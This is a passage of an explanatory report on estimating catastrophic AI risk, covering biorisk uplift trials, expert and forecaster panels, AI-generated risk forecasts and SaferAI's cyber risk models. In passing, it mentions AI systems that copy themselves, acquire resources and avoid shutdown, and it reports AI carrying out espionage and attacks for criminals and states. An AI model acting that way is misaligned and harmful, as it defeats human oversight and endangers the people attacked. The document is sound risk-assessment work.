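Most trials recruit novices because there are many of them, and because a novice being able to make a weapon would be a clear change from the past. But experts need less help to become dangerous. In a made-up example, 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at an attack and ten experts each have a 10% chance, so each group would produce one expected success. If AI multiplied the novices' chances by 1.4 and doubled the experts' chances, it would add 0.4 expected successes among the novices and one among the experts.

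The limited evidence suggests that experts may gain at least as much as novices. In OpenAI's 2024 planning trial of GPT-4, which included 50 experts and 50 students, AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates planned significantly better with its models than with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

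No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. METR explains that such trials will be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in a procedure that others have already carried out. Research with real potential for misuse also needs closer oversight. METR recommends piloting these trials now, since the designs will take several attempts to get right.

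### Models change faster than trials

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR counted four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run a trial like this on each one.

METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, proposes running large trials about every six months, each covering several models. Companies would keep using benchmarks between trials, and the trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four took over a year to set it up and run it. METR thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. A trial large enough to detect a rise from 6% to 12% with a two-sided test would need 712 participants, nearly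 five times as many as this one had.

This plan works only if a company can respond to what a trial finds. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good ones take months to develop.

A trial measures different things depending on whether the model's safeguards are on. Active Site's participants used models without the usual safety filters, so the trial shows what an attacker could gain by getting around them. Finding no large uplift without filters is more reassuring than finding none with them on. If a trial without filters finds a large uplift, an assessor still has to estimate how often the filters would stop a real attacker. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants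 reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

People may also become better at using AI after a trial ends. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. But four hours of training may have been too little to teach people to use the models well.

### What a trial cannot ethically test

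Testing the danger directly would mean asking untrained people to make a weapon, which no ethics board would allow. Hong and colleagues instead had participants work with a harmless virus and unconnected materials, so that even completing every task would not produce anything dangerous. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and all the ingredients. A real attacker would have to get these without being noticed, and AI might or might not help with that.

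These precautions make the tasks easier than a real attack in some ways, but an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. The 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not estimates of the chance that a novice could build a biological weapon, even with 2025 models. Gupta and colleagues' planning study has the same limit, because nobody can check whether the experts who graded the plans were right about which ones would work.

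## Asking experts and forecasters

No trial can measure the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, so any estimate of it depends on judgement. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting such judgements as numbers. Much of the procedure is designed to prevent the most senior or most talkative person in a group from determining everyone else's answers.

### How an elicitation works

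Experts usually start by writing down their estimates privately. They then see the others' estimates and reasons, and revise their own in private. Finally, the organisers combine the revised estimates.

In the Delphi method, experts give and revise their estimates through anonymous questionnaires and never need to meet. The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who first answered in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the panel's answers, along with anonymous reasons for them, and could then revise their own answers. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which also showed how unsure they were.

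In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first researches the question alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The group then talks, mainly to find out who has read the question differently or knows of other evidence, and nobody has to agree. To compare the experts' ranges, the organisers adjust them to a common level of confidence, such as 90%. For example, if an expert's best guess is 2%, with 70% confidence in a range from 0.5% to 10%, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 12%.

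The median and the mean can both be fair summaries of a survey, yet give very different estimates of risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

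### What the panels answered

In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. They estimated it without assuming any scenario, and also under each of two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

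In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks four leading AI models a similar question. The table gives medians, and the AIRO figures date from 10 September.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
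| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecast is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, because very little of the forecast risk comes soon. The forecast chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% in the first 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which means the average yearly risk after the first 12 months is about 14 times as high as the risk during them.

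The MIT panel's figures are far higher than LEAP's. Its experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%.

The 18 figures should not be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and, according to the MIT paper, catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If each risk had a 10% chance, assuming independence would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe ($1 - 0.9^{18}$).

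### Why the figures are so far apart

Most of the gap probably comes from the different thresholds. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, whereas the MIT definition starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If disasters become 4.3 times less likely with each tenfold increase in deaths, the difference between the death thresholds alone accounts for a factor of 70.

LEAP's own answers suggest an effect of about this size. The same experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller "major harm event" (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen if it ever did, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031, which is close to the MIT panel's figures and about 50 times LEAP's 0.3%.

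Differences in how the questions were framed add to the gap. When the MIT experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Forecasters answering LEAP's question with no scenario were free to expect such precautions. The MIT paper also reports means, while LEAP reports medians. In the survey of AI researchers, the choice between mean and median alone changed the result by a factor of three.

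The five levels of harm may have raised the MIT figures too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. Psychologists have found that people tend towards even splits like this. This tendency could help explain why all 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups than for others, got at least 5% even with precautions. It's hard to see how such unequal performance would kill a million people by 2030, although the scale also counted harm to civil rights.

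The choice of panel can also affect the estimates. Some of the MIT experts put themselves forward through a public form, and each rated only the risks in their own field. The paper acknowledges that both practices could favour people who are more worried than most. In an earlier tournament, described below, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. For LEAP's smaller event, however, superforecasters gave 70%, slightly more than the experts, so the choice of panel seems to matter most for extreme outcomes.

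Together, these differences could explain the whole factor of 70 even if the panels don't really disagree. We can't say exactly how much each difference contributes, because the two panels answered different questions. Asking the MIT experts LEAP's question would be easy and would resolve most of this uncertainty.

A low median is also compatible with some people in the field being alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". LEAP's median for 2030 would still be 0.3% even if nearly half of its experts agreed with him.

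### Argument changed few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce this kind of disagreement by having experts talk to each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part for four months, with rewards for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Few changed their minds, and the AI experts still gave a probability of extinction about eight times the superforecasters'.

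*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study by the institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the course of the study, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

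Bayes' rule helps to explain why they moved so little. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if catastrophe is coming})}{P(\text{evidence if it is not})}$$

Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The sceptics should go from 0.12% to 0.24%, and the worried group from 20% to 33%. These correct updates leave the groups further apart in percentage points. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and an argument that both sides have already heard is much weaker than that.

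The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. So much of the dispute was about whether disaster could come this century, rather than whether powerful AI is dangerous at all.

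### The track record

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, though nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. The AI results surprised almost everyone. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

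The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern when he compared 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own, with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, by a little.

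| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
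| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers in December 2024: around 2054 | September 2026 |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a more accurate panel, whose median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were mostly close. Its members volunteered after seeing the survey on social media or in an AI newsletter, and they tended to expect both rapid progress and a high risk of catastrophe.

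The tournament found no sign that people who were right about progress were also right about the danger. The correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk was close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

There is a good reason to keep the two apart. The risk depends on how fast AI improves and also on how likely a catastrophe is at each speed:

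$$P(C) = P(\text{rapid})\,P(C \mid \text{rapid}) + P(\text{slow})\,P(C \mid \text{slow})$$

LEAP's figures for 2050 are a 5% risk under rapid progress and a 1% risk under slow progress. If we ignore anything in between, a forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance gets a total risk of 1.8%. Raising that chance to 60% would be a very large change of mind about AI, but it raises the risk only to 3.4%. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once capable systems exist. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and we can't tell from benchmark scores whether they are right.

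Todd's review also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though they underestimated what it could do. Catastrophic harm might lag behind capability as economic effects have, or it might not, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise.

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

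One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the similar cases, or "reference classes". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one should come. They can also use physics to work out roughly how large an asteroid must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns are how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

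What remains is the forecaster's intuition, which a sceptic might accept from someone with a good record. But ordinary scores barely punish people who exaggerate small risks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the error adds on average

$$(q - p)^2$$

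to the score. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is too high by a factor of 10,000, and loses about 0.0001 points.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with the Brier score that the first is better. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough. That is still far more than the 172 questions in a tournament, but AI models could perhaps answer that many because they don't get tired.

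They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Combining many forecasts can't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

They advised anyone who did use the numbers to trust superforecasters over AI experts, but in the tournament the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. Combining forecasts therefore does help on questions that events can settle, but this result doesn't show whether it helps with extinction.

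Forecasters can also answer that governments have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is treating the danger as small. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* how forecasting can improve our understanding of such dangers. A written forecast at least lets others examine its reasoning and check its shorter-term predictions.

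One reader of the essay raised a related objection, asking how its authors can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer that a state needs a justification its citizens could reasonably accept before it limits their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a political principle, not a finding about forecasts. Someone who thinks companies should have to show that a dangerous product is safe will put the burden on the other side, given the same evidence.

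Narrower questions partly avoid the problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Testers can check whether a model has that ability. The fivefold increase is still a judgement, but trials like Active Site's can test part of the reasoning behind it.

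A panel's comparisons between scenarios are probably more trustworthy than its absolute estimates. An expert who exaggerates every risk tenfold will still give the right ratio between the risk under rapid progress and the risk under slow progress. LEAP's ratio is five for both 2050 and 2100. That ratio is useful to a government deciding whether the speed of AI development matters, even if the 2% estimate is badly wrong.

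### When AI models forecast AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes its weekly model forecasts as a supplement to human ones. AIRO uses four models from the top of a general capability index, each from a different family. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

AI models' forecasts deserve some trust. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

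Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on predicting AI progress and on answering conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The models have done both badly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago they were significantly worse at conditional questions. They have also underestimated AI progress, as have the best human forecasters. AIRO uses conditional questions to show how capabilities affect risk. Each model's forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 when the question assumed faster progress over six months than the model had forecast. That factor deserves less confidence than the models' record on elections or prices might suggest.

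A more basic worry is that the models may be repeating human estimates of the same risk, because the text they learn from includes those estimates. Kauk put the question from the 2023 researcher survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

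Agreement among 241 models therefore means much less than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the matter. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasters are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth two, and AIRO's four are worth 1.6. Nobody knows the real correlation for this question, but models that train on much the same text could easily exceed 0.5.

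Newer models' forecasts are also closer to one another than older models' forecasts were. That might be because newer models are better at reasoning about AI, or because they were trained on more of the same published estimates. AIRO could strengthen the second effect, since its forecasts are now on the web and could be used to train the next generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something similar for people. They expected later forecasters to start from published medians, so that estimates would converge without new evidence.

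AIRO's models are at least not copying LEAP, because their 6% for 2050 is three times the experts' figure. Their forecasts also vary, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. To test how much the forecasts depend on other published estimates, researchers could run the same models with every page about AI risk surveys removed from their searches, then again with a fictitious survey added that puts the risk at 0.1%. If the fictitious survey made the forecasts fall sharply, AIRO would mostly be reporting human opinion second-hand. Removing the published estimates from a model's training data, as Kauk suggests, would be a better test but much more expensive.

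## Combining the evidence in a quantitative risk model

Incident records, capability tests, trials and expert panels each provide part of the evidence an assessor needs, but their results come in different units. A benchmark score is a percentage of tasks solved, a trial result is a comparison of success rates, and a crime report gives a total in dollars. To combine them, an assessor can build a quantitative risk model by setting out how an attack leads to harm, assigning a number to each part and calculating the total.

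SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed procedure for this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent a much larger range of risks.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each part without AI, to get the baseline.
4. Choose measurements of AI systems, such as benchmark scores, that are relevant to each part.
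5. Ask experts how each part would change if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total loss.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this procedure to cybercrime. Its most fully documented example is ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals steal a company's files, lock the company out of them and demand payment.

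### The risk without AI

SaferAI sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. This gave 560 possible combinations, of which it kept nine, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing weapons designs. It favoured common, realistic attacks and left out any in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. So if AI raises the risk in most of the nine, we can conclude little from that about cybercrime as a whole.

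For each scenario, SaferAI calculates the expected yearly loss $L$ from four factors:

$$L = A \times n \times P \times D$$

Here $A$ is the number of criminal groups, $n$ is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success. This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split into $A$ and $n$ because AI might both draw in new criminals and let existing ones work faster.

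Since the factors multiply, moderate increases in all of them produce a large increase in the total. If AI raises each factor by half, the loss grows about fivefold:

$$1.5^4 \approx 5.1$$

For the ransomware baseline, SaferAI started with the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers and narrowed them down.

| Criminals counted | Number |
|---|---|
| All who rent ransomware | 700 |
| Organised groups of about ten people | 200 |
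| Groups that target small businesses of the chosen size | 80 |
| Groups that both steal files and lock them | 32 |
| Groups that get in through a flaw in software | about 10 |

Several of these numbers are rough. SaferAI assumed that 40% of groups both steal and lock files, because one source gave that figure in a usable form. Other sources found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may have involved theft alone. If the true share were 90%, there would be about 21 groups instead of 10, and the baseline loss would double.

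SaferAI estimated the number of attempts a year in several ways. A group of ten would have enough working hours for about 150. Records of successful attacks, combined with a 10% success rate, suggest about 350. A group that wanted one paid ransom a month would need about 400, because only about 30% of successful attacks lead to payment. SaferAI settled on 200.

With 10 groups, 200 attempts each a year and a 10% success rate, we should expect 200 successful attacks a year. If 30% of the victims pay an average of $100,000, ransoms come to $6 million, excluding lost business and repairs. But SaferAI's estimates range from 1 to 40 groups and from 75 to 500 attempts each. At the same success rate, the low ends give about 8 successful attacks a year and the high ends give 2,000. These figures do not yet include any effect of AI.

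An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews work, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

### From benchmark scores to attacks

Almost no direct data exists on how much a given AI system changes the number of ransomware attacks, so SaferAI uses two benchmarks instead. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or repair.

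The experts estimate how likely criminals are to succeed at a given stage of the attack if the criminals have full access to an AI system and a particular task is the hardest it can reliably solve. They do this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. The ransomware model has ten parts that need estimates, so each expert has to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

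Because this takes so much work, the human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts with five different professional backgrounds and make the same kinds of estimates.

A benchmark score is sometimes only weakly linked to how much an AI system would help with a crime. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, and the human experts disagreed widely about whether a system that is good at hacking would also help criminals negotiate a ransom. Some pointed out that AI systems' skills used to improve together, but newer training methods can make a system much better at programming while hardly improving its writing.

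Converting a system's overall score into the hardest task it can solve also loses information. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system it knew of had found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

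The "state of the art" in the study is 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from a system built on OpenAI's o3. SaferAI noted that the BountyBench figure was probably already out of date in 2025. Cybench scores were also rising quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had solved only about 20% of the tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of models, so the best current systems have very probably passed both scores. SaferAI's estimates for an AI system that solves every task may now be the better guide. However, the risk model can't distinguish between systems that solve every task on both benchmarks.

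### From ranges to a total

An expert's best guess and range have to become a probability distribution before a computer can combine them with others. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

Suppose an expert's best guess for some stage is 10%, and they are 90% sure the true figure is between 3% and 36%. A Beta distribution with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10$ fits these answers. Its peak is at 10%, but its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 17%, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it.

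For quantities such as the number of groups, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched between a lowest value $a$ and a highest value $b$. If $m$ is the most likely value, the mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If we treat the ends of the baseline ranges as absolute limits, the mean number of groups is 13.5 and the mean number of attempts per group is about 229, compared with best guesses of 10 and 200. Multiplying the means gives about 3,100 attempts a year, while multiplying the best guesses gives 2,000. An assessor who multiplies best guesses will therefore understate the expected loss whenever the ranges extend further above the best guesses than below them.

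SaferAI combines the distributions by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every part of the risk model from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of possible losses. This is better than multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together. If the number of groups and the number of attempts are independent, there is only a 0.25% chance that both are above the top of their 90% ranges.

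Taking every value from the same expert also matters. Suppose half the experts think AI changes nothing and half think it doubles all four factors. Keeping each expert's answers together gives losses of either 1 or 16 times the baseline, with an average of 8.5. Drawing each factor separately from a random expert would give an average of only about 5, and most of the draws would combine answers in a way that no expert believes.

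The resulting range covers the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not the variation in losses from year to year, so the loss in a given year could fall well outside it even if the experts were right about the average.

### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with 2025's best AI than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. Estimated losses were significantly higher again with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four factors was the main cause across all scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

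The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools in 2025 would hinder or mislead such skilled attackers. But part of the decrease arises because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline's best guess for the number of groups is 10, with a range from 1 to 40, the PERT mean is 13.5. A simulated expert who also guesses 10, but with a range from 5 to 15, gives a mean of 10. The expected loss then falls by about a quarter even though the best guess has not changed. The same effect could have made some of the seven increases look too small.

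Real cases also cast doubt on the claim that AI was no help in espionage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, uncovered by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. At that pace, one person would make 204 attempts a year, about as many as SaferAI's baseline assumes for a group of ten. Yet the number of attempts was not the largest cause of change in any of SaferAI's scenarios. A single case striking enough to publicise can't show what is typical, but it suggests that the simulated experts may have underestimated the number of attempts.

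The ransomware scenario, which both kinds of expert assessed, points the same way. On probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. On quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply. If all three quantities were 70% lower, the total would be lower by a factor of about 37:

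$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. A few very high estimates also pulled the mean of the human experts' distribution above the entire middle half of the results.

We can't assume that the humans were right. One of the nine estimated a factor with AI help at a third of its baseline value, possibly because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts also made mistakes. They sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too.

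SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and treats them as a starting point for criticism. It has more confidence in comparisons, such as those used to decide which risks to address first. That is sensible, but comparisons between scenarios are also unreliable if the simulated experts underestimate some factors more than others.

Some omissions make the estimates too high. SaferAI assumes that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. If safeguards denied AI help to 80% of attackers, for example, the added loss would fall by roughly 80%.

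A more important omission for catastrophic risk is rare, enormous losses, which experts find hard to account for when they estimate an average. This makes the estimates too low. Suppose 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but someone who pictures a typical attack will estimate $1 million. SaferAI recommends modelling such extreme losses separately, and until someone does, its models are better suited to ordinary crime than to disasters.

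### When stages succeed together

A ransomware attack succeeds only if the criminals complete a series of stages, such as getting into the network and locking the files. If $s_i$ means that stage $i$ succeeds, the probability of completing all $k$ stages is

$$P = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_k \mid s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

Each term is the probability of succeeding at a stage given success at every earlier stage. People often replace these terms with the overall success rate of each stage, which can cause a very large error.

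Suppose an attack has five stages, and attackers succeed at each one 50% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time:

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

Now suppose that half of all attackers have an AI system that is good at everything involved, which gives them a 90% chance at each stage, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average success rate at each stage is still 50%, but the whole attack succeeds about 30% of the time:

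$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.30$$

The difference arises because the attackers who complete the first stage are mostly the ones with good AI. The chance of completing the first stage is 50%, but for attackers who complete it, the chance of completing the next is 82%, and after that it is 89% or 90% at each stage. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, 30%.

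SaferAI asks its experts for conditional probabilities of this kind. It also asks for a separate set of estimates at each level of AI ability, which removes some of the correlation that arises because better AI helps at every stage. As with Carlsmith's premises, the result still depends heavily on whether the experts imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. An expert who forgets to do this and gives 50% for each of five stages will understate the risk by a factor of nearly ten.

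Correlation instead lowers the chance of a successful attack when attackers need only one of several routes to work. Two independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one works. If the same defence blocks both or neither, the chance is 50%. SaferAI treats alternative routes as independent and has a separate rule for cases in which trying one route rules out the others.

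SaferAI's risk models leave out other correlations. More criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed, but the models do not link the number of attempts to the success rate. Errors in these two factors can also cancel out. SaferAI calculated one of its estimates of the number of attempts by dividing known successes by a 10% success rate. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply twice as many attempts but the same number of successes. Varying the two factors independently would then exaggerate the uncertainty.

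The most serious shared error may be in the tests. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, every estimate based on its score will be too low. SaferAI expects that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if its risk models included it. If the true value of each of the four factors is 1.5 times its estimate, the true loss is about five times the estimated loss.

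### Testing whether a threshold is crossed

SaferAI estimates how much an attack costs. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson, Raman and colleagues instead consider whether AI has made the risk high enough to require action. They criticise AI companies' current thresholds for relying on capability tests or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence about harm. Many also lack numbers. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for a low-skilled attacker but doesn't quantify it. Magic, a smaller AI company, is more specific. One of its criteria is a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert to find previously unknown software flaws.

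Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and the probability of each item depends on its causes. SaferAI's risk models are also simple Bayesian networks, but they mostly follow one attack from beginning to end. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider system, including defences. Their case study is AI-assisted phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money).

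A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose AI writes half of all fraudulent emails. Employees fall for 15% of the AI-written ones that reach them and 5% of the others, and a filter stops 60% of both kinds. The chance that an email succeeds is

$$(0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.05) \times 0.4 = 4\%$$

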